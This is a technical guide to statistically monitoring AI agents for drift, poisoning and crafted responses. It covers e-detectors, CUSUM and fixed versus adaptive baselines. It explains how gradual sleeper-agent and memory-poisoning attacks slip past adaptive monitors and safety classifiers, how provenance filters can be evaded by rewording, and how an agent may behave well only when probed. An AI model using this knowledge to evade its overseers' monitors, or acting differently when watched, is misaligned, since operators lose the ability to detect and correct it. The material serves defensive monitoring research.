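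The operator can also control false alarms, without knowing how the scores are distributed, by treating monitoring as gambling. An imaginary bettor stakes money that the agent's behaviour has changed, and the operator designs the bets to make no money on average as long as it hasn't. If the bettor still becomes rich, the behaviour has probably changed.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, build on this idea, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo had developed for change detection under the name "e-detectors". Before each new observation $X_t$, the bettor chooses a function $f_t$, using only past observations, that should give higher values after the change than before it. The return on the bet is

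$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f_t(X)],$$

the difference between the new value and the average value under the old behaviour. The bettor stakes a fraction $\lambda$, small enough to rule out bankruptcy, so each unit of money turns into $1 + \lambda r_t$. While nothing has changed, the average return is zero, and a unit is still worth one unit on average however long the betting goes on.

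A bettor who started with a single unit could lose most of it before the change arrived. An e-detector therefore adds a fresh unit before every observation, and the total wealth is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The operator raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches a chosen level $A$. The bound on false alarms follows in two steps. Suppose nothing has changed and the alarm comes at time $\tau$. By then the bettor has put in $\tau$ units, and since the bets are fair, the expected wealth at the alarm is at most the expected value of $\tau$. But the wealth at the alarm is at least $A$, so

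$$A \le \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The average run length is therefore at least $A$, whatever the shape of the distribution. An operator who wants no more than one false alarm in 500 observations sets $A = 500$.

Suppose the bettor watches restaurant reviews for mentions of ambiance, which normally appear in 52% of them, and stakes half of each unit. A review that mentions ambiance multiplies the wealth by 1.24, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.74. At the normal 52% rate, the multiplier averages exactly 1. If the share of mentions rises to 88%, wealth typically grows by about 17% per review, and a unit staked at the moment of the change reaches 500 after about 40 reviews. The whole pot reaches 500 sooner because it also contains other units.

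CUSUM is closely related to a basic e-detector. Adding the logarithms of returns is equivalent to multiplying the returns, so a CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the wealth of the unit with the most wealth, while a basic e-detector tracks the total wealth of all units. The betting bound is cautious. A one-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ has a wealth threshold of $e^5 \approx 148$, which guarantees a run length of 148, but the true figure for normal scores is about 930. An operator who knows the distribution can therefore use a lower threshold and get earlier alarms.

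### What the guarantee needs

In practice nobody knows the exact average of $f_t$ under the old behaviour. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of $m$ clean observations. The bets are then only approximately fair, and the proof guarantees the run length only in the limit as $m$ grows. It also requires that:

- the observations are independent of each other, and the calibration set comes from the same old behaviour but is independent of the live stream;
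- the bettor chooses $f_t$ before seeing $X_t$ and without looking at the calibration set;
- the values of $f_t$ are bounded, and the bettor picks from a family of functions limited enough for calibration averages to approach the true averages for all of them at once;
- a technical condition rules out extreme behaviour in the alarm times.

Independence is the hardest of these to satisfy for an agent with memory or long sessions.

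Zhou and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated streams without a change, using calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations. The measured run length was longer than the target in nearly every setting, but it fell short with 10 calibration observations and a target of 10,000. This makes sense because any error in the calibration average gives the bettor a small unfair advantage or disadvantage on every bet, and an advantage has more time to build up over a long run. The simulations are encouraging for targets of a few hundred, but an operator who wants one false alarm in 33,600 checks should use far more than 30 observations and test the result.

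### What the bettor can learn

The method's main appeal is that the bettor can choose $f_t$ as evidence arrives. A CUSUM monitors one score that the operator picked in advance. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the bettor guesses where a change might have started, trains a classifier to separate observations before and after that point, and bets on the classifier's output.

They gave the classifier different kinds of input. Some bettors used embeddings. Another used the language model gpt-4.1-mini to propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed and then answer them for each observation. An ensemble averaged the wealth of an embedding bettor and the question-based one. For comparison, they ran monitors with scores fixed in advance, including one that measured similarity to a written description of the true change. Every monitor used 30 calibration observations.

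| Stream | Change | Share before and after | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | More mentions of ambiance | 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | More yellow bills | 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | More white crowns | 30% to 95% | Ensemble |
| Edits to clinical notes | Update to the drafting model | Not known | Ensemble and embeddings |

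On the reviews, the question-asking bettor soon arrived at questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and it was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true difference in advance. The fixed monitor with a written description of the change was surprisingly slow. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a text whose embedding points in the direction of a real shift, which is a warning for operators who plan to define their scores that way.

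The clinical test comes closest to monitoring a deployed system. An AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco drafted notes for rheumatologists, and the vendor updated its model in February 2026 without saying what had changed. The monitors were run on doctors' edits to the drafts from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%, consistent with doctors' reports that the new drafts were more concise. The drift was an improvement, as it was with ChatGPT-5's replies to delusional users.

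Zhou and colleagues plot the delays but don't tabulate them, so the ranking of the monitors is better supported than the size of the gain. They ran streams without a change only for the reviews and photographs, and only for monitors that did not use a language model. They argue that the question-asking bettor's design gives it the same guarantee, but this requires the language model to answer its questions consistently over time. If a provider updates that model without notice, the monitor itself drifts and may raise a false alarm.

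The tests also included only a short period before the change. The clinical streams had 100 notes before the update, and the monitor placed no bets during the first 75 while the classifier gathered data. Cost could matter too. Language-model calls for a typical clinical stream of 250 notes cost $13.59, while a CUSUM costs almost nothing to run.

### CUSUM inside a running agent

An operator can also use CUSUM within a single task to catch a failing agent before it finishes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) records 43 numbers at each step of a run. They describe the text the agent produced, its uncertainty about each token, and its actions, including tool choice, response time and errors. A small neural network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the prediction error is the monitored score.

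Each group has its own CUSUM, which starts at zero in every run, and the monitor takes the largest of the three as its combined statistic. Averaging all 43 numbers would dilute a change confined to the four that measure uncertainty. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest value the combined statistic reaches in each healthy validation run, usually so that 5% of those runs exceed it. The false-alarm rate is therefore the probability of a false alarm in a run, not an average run length.

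Dubey collected 2,823 runs with three local models and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. In the paper's introduction, Dubey counts 770 runs with real tools, but a later section describes every run that way. Dubey injected a failure at a known step in many of the runs. The table gives the share of failures that the main monitor detected in nine collections of agent runs, some of which lacked certain types of failure.

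| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| An abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| A wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in an agent's actions but poor at detecting bad content that leaves them unchanged. This weakness comes from the score rather than from CUSUM. When Dubey added nine measurements of whether tool results were well formed and relevant, detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59% across the pooled data.

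False alarms were a bigger problem. In a test at the agents' normal temperature, the monitor caught 54% of failed runs but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy ones (17%). A 5% false alarm rate would have meant about three. Results on Dubey's simulated data were much better, with 71% of failures detected and 4.4% false alarms, but Dubey built the signs of failure into those data and bases no claims about deployment on them.

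On the same 63 healthy runs, simple rules raised no false alarms. One rule, which recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results, caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%. Where a task allows such rules, an operator should use them first, then use statistics for what the rules can't check.

The monitor also needs a separate baseline for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and ran it on another with the same tasks and tools, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885. On AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs that Dubey did not create, the monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.745, but at the 5% threshold it detected only 4.8% of the failures.

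Part of the reason is that accumulating evidence takes time, and 61% of those failures occurred with three or fewer steps left in the run. Neither the CUSUM monitor nor a simpler one without memory detected any of these. When at least nine steps remained, the CUSUM monitor caught 51% of failures and the simpler one caught 17%, but only 53 of the 771 failures left that much time. For short tasks, then, the operator gains little from using CUSUM within a run and may do better by giving each run one score and accumulating the scores over many runs.

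Every monitor of this type that Dubey tested missed slow changes of goal, although CUSUM is meant to detect small, persistent changes. These monitors score each step by how far it departs from a prediction based on earlier steps. When an agent's goal moves slowly, each step is close to the prediction, so the error stays near normal and the CUSUM has nothing to add up. Only a measure of how consistent a run was with its earlier steps responded, and the response was weak.

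## Detecting slow-drift poisoning

A baseline that keeps learning from recent data can miss slow changes for the same reason Dubey's monitors did. In slow-drift poisoning, an attacker influences an agent gradually, so that no single step passes the threshold while the total change keeps growing. The influence may come from planted documents, conversations that leave traces in the agent's memory, or other agents that pass on false answers. If the baseline moves with the agent, the monitor compares altered behaviour with behaviour that is only slightly less altered.

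Freezing the baseline would expose slow poisoning, but it would also flag legitimate changes as drift, such as when an agent learns about new products, customers or rules.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a ramp

Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean starts to rise by 0.005 per observation. One operator compares each new score with a fixed baseline of zero. Another compares it with the mean of the previous 200 scores. On average those scores are about 100 observations old, so the trailing mean lags behind the current mean by

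$$0.005 \times \frac{200+1}{2} \approx 0.5.$$

Once the ramp fills the window, the gap stays at 0.5 however far the agent drifts.

| Observations since the ramp began | Current mean | Trailing mean | Gap from trailing mean | Gap from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

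With a fixed baseline and three-sigma limits, half of all scores raise an alarm by observation 600, and 98% do by observation 1,000. The trailing baseline would produce four or five alarms over all 1,000 observations, compared with about three for an unchanged agent. The ramp also widens the limits slightly because it spreads out the scores inside the window.

A longer window makes the same ramp easier to detect. With 2,000 scores instead of 200, the gap would eventually reach 5. But after a legitimate change, the old behaviour would stay in the window ten times as long, and the chart could raise false alarms for most of that time.

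CUSUM is better at detecting this ramp. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a steady gap of 0.5 triggers an alarm after about 38 observations on average, if we ignore the error in the trailing mean. A ramp one-tenth as steep leaves a gap of only 0.05, which takes about 430 observations on average to trigger an alarm, barely fewer than the 465 for an unchanged agent. Yet after 10,000 observations the agent has moved by five standard deviations. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM would by then raise an alarm about every two observations.

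### The detection window

A sudden shift also disappears into a moving baseline, as Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove. Their adaptive chart takes the mean $\hat\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$ of the previous $w$ scores, and raises an alarm when the new score $S_t$ lies more than $k$ of those standard deviations from that mean. Suppose normal scores are independent and all follow one distribution, and at time $t^*$ the whole distribution moves by $\delta$ without changing shape. Their detection-window lemma states that

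$$P(\text{alarm at } t) = \alpha \quad \text{for all } t \geq t^* + w,$$

where $\alpha$ is the ordinary false-alarm probability. The proof takes only a few lines. An alarm depends on the ratio

$$\frac{S_t - \hat\mu_t}{\hat\sigma_t}.$$

After $w$ observations, the current score and every score in the window contain the same extra $\delta$, so it cancels out. The chart therefore has only $w$ observations in which to detect the shift, and detection becomes less likely with each one because the visible shift shrinks, falling to $\delta/2$ after half a window. If the change also alters the spread of the scores, the alarm rate may still differ from its original level after the window has passed.

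CUSUM has the same problem when its baseline moves. Helm and colleagues point out that its increments return to normal once the window contains only shifted scores, so it keeps only the evidence it gathered while those scores were entering the window. If the gap always stays below the allowance $k$, little evidence builds up at all. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids this, but it also accumulates legitimate drift.

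### Agents that learn from one another

Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline on five simulated agents, each running gpt-4o-mini with its own store of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, like questions about the weather, had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

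The monitor sent every agent the same questions and mapped the replies with Bridgeford and Helm's method. It then compared the whole group across dates and reduced the group's state on each date to a single number, the monitored score.

With no attacker present, a chart whose limits were fixed using iterations 100 to 300 soon raised repeated alarms, because the group kept changing as it learned, while a chart based on the latest 200 iterations raised few. Stopping the agents from learning would have kept the score steady, but agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance.

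Helm and colleagues then turned one agent into a "sleeper", which behaved normally at first and later began to answer some questions with a planted phrase. When it switched quickly, the score jumped and the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply and then partly recovered. When the sleeper switched gradually, the chart's limits moved with the score, so it raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy slid to a lower level and stayed there.

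To find out how often this happens, they ran 100 simulations with no attacker, 100 with a fast attack and 100 with a slow attack that reached the same peak. Calling a language model for all of these would have cost too much, so they used a simple rule instead. An honest agent gave its stored answer if it had one and otherwise said it didn't know. It repeated a planted phrase found in its memory 80% of the time, roughly the rate Helm and colleagues had seen with the real model. The slow attack set off fewer alarms than the fast one whether the limits were set at two, three or five standard deviations. At five, it was nearly indistinguishable from no attack, but few operators would choose such wide limits to detect small changes.

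Larger simulations with the same kind of rule included 100 sleepers among 100,000 agents, each connected to about 1,000 others. The planted phrase reached the memories of 57% of the honest agents, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without sleepers. When the agents shared only 50 questions, however, a single sleeper reached every honest agent, and in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%. Such a rise is clear over thousands of checks in paired simulations, but an operator with one system and no clean copy to compare it with could easily overlook it.

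Helm and colleagues built the map from all dates at once, including dates after the attack, so none of this was live monitoring. A live monitor would need a reference period to fix the map's coordinates, and an attacker active during that period could influence those coordinates.

### What the theory proves

The main theorem in the paper concerns gradual attacks on an adaptive chart. For any displacement of the group up to a certain ceiling, and with enough sleeper agents, some gradual attack will very probably achieve it while keeping

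$$P(\text{alarm at } t) \leq \alpha + \varepsilon$$

at every check. The excess $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes if the attack lasts long enough, because the same total influence, spread over more windows, leaves less in each.

The theorem assumes that normal scores are independent and follow one distribution. It also assumes that the group's average displacement grows in proportion to the number of bad answers and becomes more predictable as the number of sleepers rises, and that the effect on the score at each step shrinks as bad answers become rarer. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails in practice and in their own simulations, and that they assumed the other conditions instead of deriving them from how agents behave. The theorem also requires a minimum number of sleepers, so it may not cover the single sleeper in their five-agent experiment.

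The bound also applies to each check separately. With 200 scores in the window and three-sigma limits, an adaptive chart gives a false alarm about once in 320 checks. A slower attack is harder to detect statistically, but it overlaps with more of these false alarms, so a team that investigates every alarm properly would have more chances to find it by luck. An attack that lasts 3,200 checks would overlap with about ten false alarms.

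Helm and colleagues infer a "learning-security tradeoff" from this. An adaptive baseline accepts legitimate learning but also admits slow attackers, while a fixed baseline catches attackers but flags legitimate learning. They state this as a theorem, but they prove only the two failures, not that a fixed baseline catches every attack. It would struggle to catch an attack that stopped half a standard deviation from the baseline. They also claim that when a legitimate shift exceeds the control limit, the probability that a fixed baseline raises a false alarm approaches 1. This is too strong for a single check, since a shift just past the limit triggers an alarm only about half the time if scores are normally distributed. Over many checks, an alarm does become almost certain.

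Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture that no monitor can avoid the trade-off against every adversary, though nobody has proved this. The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that sees only scores, because no calculation can separate honest learning from slow poisoning if both produce identical scores. But operators often have other evidence, such as who wrote a memory entry or whether a release preceded the change. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even with access to tool calls and memory writes, though they call this an open question. Their closest suggestion to a practical improvement, which they have not tested, is to run an adaptive Shewhart chart and an adaptive CUSUM together, since an attack that evades one may be caught by the other.

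### Limiting how far the baseline can move

Network security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, examined intrusion detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like from training data, which gives attackers a reason to tamper with it. They evaluated ways to poison one such detector, based on principal component analysis (PCA), and developed a defence. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, calls the gradual form of the attack "Boiling Frog" poisoning.

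Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data such an attack needs. Their detector represents each observation as a point, averages the points to get a centre, and flags any new point that lies further than a radius $r$ from it. The attacker can only add points, and only those that the detector accepts will influence the centre. In a baseline of fixed size $n$, each accepted point can move the centre by at most $r/n$. After $i$ points, the centre has moved by at most

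$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii. If the detector instead keeps every point it has ever seen, each new one counts for less than the last, and the limit becomes

$$D_i \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

For a baseline of 1,000 points, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 hostile points in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second. Moving it by five radii takes 5,000 and at least 147,000, respectively. Long memory is a strong defence, but it slows the baseline's response to legitimate change almost as much.

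Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve the variety of the original data. In simulations with a window of 100 points, the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and faster in spaces with more dimensions. With many dimensions, this rule was less secure than simple averaging. That matters for agents because text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

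Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of the points comes from the attacker and the rest from ordinary users whose behaviour is stable. The ordinary points keep pulling the centre back. From the update rule that Kloft and Laskov use, the average displacement levels off at

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack continues. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the centre by about 0.11 radii, and one who supplies half can move it by a full radius. This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary points.

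An operator can apply this by capping how much any one caller contributes to the baseline. The baseline will then under-represent the heaviest legitimate users, whose normal activity may look unusual. An attacker can also get around the cap by using many accounts. If the attacker has altered the agent itself, for example through its memory, responses to honest users no longer pull the baseline back towards normal, because those responses change too. In Helm and colleagues' simulations, the honest agents passed on the planted phrase themselves.

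Another safeguard is to stop updating the baseline when false alarms become unusually frequent. As the attacker shifts the centre, more ordinary points fall outside the radius, and Kloft and Laskov show that capping these false alarms limits the attacker's gain. However, the baseline doesn't adjust to legitimate changes while updates are paused.

### A protected baseline beside the recent one

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a monitoring standard that requires both a fixed baseline and an adaptive one. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd, submitted it as an individual on 15 April 2026, and it has no formal standing. Its expiry date is 17 October 2026, so anyone who plans to build on it should look for a later version.

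AEBA lists baseline poisoning among the threats it is meant to counter. The monitor keeps a short-term baseline and a long-term reference. Sharif recommends a rolling 24-hour window for the first and a length of 90 days for the second. The monitor compares new events with both, and a significant divergence between the two is itself a reason for an alert. Sharif doesn't define "significant" or specify whether the 90-day reference stays frozen or rolls forward.

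A frozen reference can reveal slow drift that a rolling one misses. Suppose an agent produces one score an hour and its mean rises by one standard deviation a month. A rolling 90-day mean would lag about 1.5 standard deviations behind the 24-hour mean. If the scores are independent, the mean of 24 of them varies by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so the gap would be obvious. If the drift were ten times slower, the gap would settle at 0.15, too small to distinguish from noise. With a frozen reference, the gap would keep growing and reach 1.5 after about 15 months.

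The operator eventually has to replace a frozen reference, and until then it will flag legitimate learning, as the fixed chart did in Helm and colleagues' simulation. Its alarms are therefore better used to prompt a review than to shut an agent down. The operator also has to store the reference where neither the agent nor an intruder can edit it.

AEBA supplies some of the evidence a reviewer would need. The agent's software must sign a record of every deployment, so an abrupt shift raises an alert if no signed deployment preceded it. Each logged event contains a sequence number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous event, so deleted entries are noticeable. These measures protect the log from tampering, but they don't help when an agent accurately logs behaviour it learned from a poisoned document.

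Sharif reports no tests of the design. The draft's only complete attack example is a 30-second burst of large payments to a new recipient, a spike that a much simpler monitor would catch. Sharif also acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect an agent that was malicious from the start and never departs from its baseline.

### Comparing an agent with its peers

AEBA also defends against baseline poisoning by comparing each agent with a group of agents that do similar work. If a new product changes the questions that all support agents receive, their scores move together. If an attacker has poisoned one agent's private memory, that agent's scores move away from the rest of the group's.

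The comparison fails when the peers share the source of the poison. The table shows how three slow changes would look to an operator who uses all the comparisons together.

| What is happening | Gap from recent baseline | Gap from protected baseline | Gap from peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents learn about a new product | Small | Large | Small |
| One agent's private memory is poisoned | Small | Large | Large |
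| A memory that all agents share is poisoned | Small | Large | Small |

Shared poisoning and shared learning produce the same pattern, so the operator has to find out where the new behaviour came from. One remedy is to keep a few peers on a separate memory, though these peers will know less than the others.

Peers also have to be comparable. An agent for business customers may differ from one for consumers for legitimate reasons, and an agent could avoid detection by joining a group with looser behaviour. AEBA therefore requires a recognised authority to sign each group's membership list, which adds administrative work and makes that authority a target.

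### Reviewing updates to the baseline

When the protected reference becomes outdated, someone has to decide which new behaviour to accept. A reviewer can hold back recent interactions, read a sample and check the changes against the release record before adding the interactions to the baseline.

A reviewer should compare each proposed baseline with the earliest approved one as well as the most recent, and be able to explain the whole difference from the earliest. Suppose the baseline is updated every month, and each time the mean has moved by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. After a year, the total shift is 3.6 standard deviations. A reviewer who checked each proposal only against the previous month's baseline would approve all twelve updates, and the baseline would follow the drift much as a trailing mean does.

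Review takes staff time, and when it is delayed, the detector keeps raising alarms about legitimate changes that nobody has approved yet. Reviewers can also miss poison that looks like ordinary business content.

### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied documents of that sort. They built a chain of three agents that wrote reports from a shared memory, then added a single document that looked like a company policy. It led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules barred from the reports. The researchers were concerned that if an organisation blamed the model and retrained it, the document would remain in memory and the violations would return. They call this the "Misattribution Gap".

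The documents were hard to recognise by their content. Sixty-five of the 70 passed two specialised safety classifiers at every stage and still caused violations. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority. Two general-purpose classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the cases at the final stage, when they checked the finished reports, although the paper's abstract states that all four classifiers made no detections.

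Ahad and colleagues used three automated methods to find the cause of 64 of the agent failures. The first attributed all 64 to the model, and the abstract reports only this result. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The study is good evidence that these methods are unreliable for diagnosing memory poisoning, but it doesn't show that they always attribute failures to the model.

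Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model through adversarial testing, activation analysis or retraining cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. But the proof compares only the logs of working sessions, so an auditor could still tell the two apart by probing the same agents with an empty memory.

The attacker added only one document and the effect came quickly, so this was not slow-drift poisoning. In tests with 14 of the most effective documents, the share of outputs without violations fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was still there after 20 sessions. This drop would appear to a detector as a step, which an adaptive baseline would absorb once its window had filled, and the monitor would then treat the violations as normal. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 that found 31 companies planting content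 in the memories of AI assistants, so attacks on memory are a concern outside the laboratory too.

### Tracing and removing the poison

Ahad and colleagues tested a provenance defence, which records where each memory entry came from. It labels every document from outside the organisation when the system stores it, and the label stays attached in later sessions. When an agent retrieves a labelled document, a filter removes any instructions about which data fields to include. This stopped 107 of 110 attacks. It was less reliable on health records, where two of the models kept inserting identifiers they had inferred from earlier session outputs. An attacker could also reword the instructions to get past the filter. If an agent summarises an external document, the system stores the summary as internal, without the label. An operator could prevent this by making each summary inherit the labels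 of its sources, but after enough summarising, much of the memory would be labelled external and the label would mean little.

Another of their methods looks for documents that are retrieved for many different kinds of query. The planted documents had to reach all three agents to have their full effect, so they were retrieved far more widely than the ordinary documents, and the method separated the two groups perfectly in the test. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an attacker who planted a separate, narrower document for each agent.

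Ahad and colleagues trace a known violation to its cause by removing memory entries one at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and rerunning the agents after each removal. The first entry whose removal stops the violation is identified as the cause. This method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and flagged no entry in 14 harmless ones. Because there were only 14 harmless scenarios, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 19%. The researchers also needed six rounds of the experiment to reach their targets and changed the procedure and one of the test documents along the way, so the method might do worse on new scenarios.

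Slow poisoning would be harder to trace this way. If the influence is spread over 50 entries, removing any one changes almost nothing, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Provenance labels make the search manageable because the operator can remove all entries from one source, or all entries added in one week, and rerun the agents once for each group.

If no single source stands out, the operator can restore the whole memory from an earlier copy. This requires a copy from before the poisoning began, and it also discards everything legitimate that the agent has learned since. When the drift is a ramp, a CUSUM tends to estimate the start date too late, because early deviations are smaller than the allowance. With an allowance of $k = 0.5$ and a rise of 0.005 per observation, the sum has no steady upward trend for the first 100 observations, even with a fixed baseline. The operator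 should therefore choose a copy from well before the estimated date, run the restored agent on test tasks, and compare it with the protected baseline before using it again. They can then restore later entries in batches, starting with those from sources they trust, and test the agent after each batch. They should also discard any baseline built during the suspect period, or the monitor will flag the repaired agent's normal behavior as drift.

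## Detecting adversarially crafted responses

Slow poisoning works through many small influences, but an attacker who controls a tool or another agent that the agent consults can also do harm with a single well-chosen reply. A crafted response is one that an adversary has chosen to mislead its reader or the detector. It is also called an "adversarial target response", where the target is the agent or tool whose responses the operator is watching, but this is not a settled term. Researchers study similar attacks under names such as tool corruption, data poisoning and cascade attacks.

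Some crafted responses are meant to mislead the calling agent with false information, such as a claim that a risky investment is safe. An operator who tracks the responding agent's average accuracy will barely notice them, because that agent can tell the truth about everything else.

Other crafted responses are meant to distort the detector's data. If the operator averages scores from several agents, one extreme score can move the average enough to cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

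A target may also behave well only when it recognises a probe. The average over all probes then accurately describes how the target behaves when tested. Sending more probes makes that average more precise, but it still doesn't measure how the target behaves the rest of the time.

### Averages that resist false reports

Suppose 20 agents use the same tool, and each reports how far its behaviour has moved from normal. Eighteen report 0 and two report 10. The two high reports raise the mean to 1, but the median is still 0. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the reports at each end before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median.

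The table shows the largest number of false reports each summary tolerates. Up to that number, the result stays within the range of the honest reports, whatever values the attacker chooses.

| Summary of 20 reports | False reports tolerated | Result with 2 false reports of 10 | Result with 5 false reports of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mean after dropping 10% at each end | 2 (10%) | 0 | 1.9 |
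| Mean after dropping 20% at each end | 4 (20%) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Median | 9 (just under half) | 0 | 0 |

With ten false reports, the median jumps to 5. The number of independent reporters therefore matters, because an attacker who can register 20 new accounts can outvote 18 honest ones.

Even a minority of false reports shifts the median when honest reports vary. If 10% of reports are false and very high, the median of all reports is the value that 56% of the honest ones fall below. For normally distributed reports, that is 0.14 standard deviations too high. At 40% false reports, the error is almost a full standard deviation. The median of 20 reports normally varies by about 0.3 standard deviations, so a steady error of 0.14 is about half its usual variation, which is enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm soon.

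The median can also hide a real fault, since the two agents that reported 10 may be the only ones that used the faulty part of the tool. The median is a sensible choice for the baseline and the alarm, but somebody should still find out why those two reports were so different.

Work on detectors that resist false data began before language-model agents were common. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies classifiers that learn from a continuous stream of labelled examples. Such a classifier retrains when a drift detector signals a change. An attacker can insert false examples to trigger needless retraining or to interfere with how the classifier adapts to a real change.

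Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. It monitors the trend in the reconstruction error, which should change when the data change. To protect the network from false examples, the researchers limited how much extreme examples could influence its training and let it switch off inputs that looked like noise.

They tested the new detector on 12 streams of at least a million examples each and compared it with five existing detectors. In one experiment they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In another they inserted between 10 and 100 "concepts", each a coherent set of 250 invented examples. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the classifier that used the new detector showed no sharp fall in accuracy on any stream. With the older detectors, accuracy often approached that of random guessing.

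Korycki and Krawczyk also ranked their detector first on all 12 streams, under both attacks, by "relative loss of robustness". Their formula gives the share of performance lost to the attack, so lower values should be better, but they treat higher values as better. The accuracy curves are therefore easier to trust than these scores. Random label flips are a mild test, since they resemble the noise that the network was built to ignore. The false concepts are more realistic, but even 100 of them make up only 2.5% of the smallest streams.

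### Checking claims one at a time

A robust average protects against a few false reporters, but not against a reporter that rarely lies. One harmful lie in 100 replies still leaves an honesty average of 99%. The median is even less useful because most replies are true, so the lie doesn't affect it.

Watching for longer doesn't help if the operator pools everything. Suppose a tool answers the same 20 questions every day and always lies about one of them. A simple trust score is

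$$\text{trust} = \frac{1 + \text{true replies}}{2 + \text{all replies}},$$

which starts at one half and moves towards the share of true replies. After 10 days, the tool has given 190 true replies and 10 false ones, and its trust is 0.95. After 100 days it is still 0.95. If the operator keeps a separate score for each question, the score for the false answer is 0.08 after 10 days and 0.01 after 100.

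Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, built a trust estimator called SABER around this idea. It concerns collaborative perception, in which vehicles tell each other what their sensors detect, and they did not test it on language-model agents. A compromised vehicle might report 20 objects correctly and leave out the one car that is about to cross another driver's path. SABER works in five steps:

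1. It keeps a general trust score for each vehicle, based on all its reports.
2. For each pair of a vehicle and a nearby object, it runs a CUSUM that rises when the vehicle omits an object that others report, or reports one that others don't.
3. When the CUSUM passes a threshold, SABER starts a separate trust score for that pair. It includes recent contradictions from its memory, so the score can fall at once.
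4. It compares the vehicle's reports with those of the other vehicles, and leaves the vehicle's own reports out of the comparison. A contradiction counts for more when the other vehicles' evidence is strong.
5. The vehicle's final trust can be no higher than its lowest pair score.

The CUSUM in step 2 reduces false alarms. If SABER scored 100 honest pairs and each had a 1% chance of a very low score, the lowest score would look suspicious 63% of the time.

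Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 simulated driving scenes, each with three to five vehicles, one of them hostile. Each test had ten frames of normal driving followed by ten frames of attack. The table compares SABER with MATE, an earlier method that pools evidence across objects, on attacks that target a single object in shared lists of detected objects.

| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged during the attack | Vehicles flagged before the attack |
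|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| Hide a real object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Invent an object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% | 22.3% |
| Invent an object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

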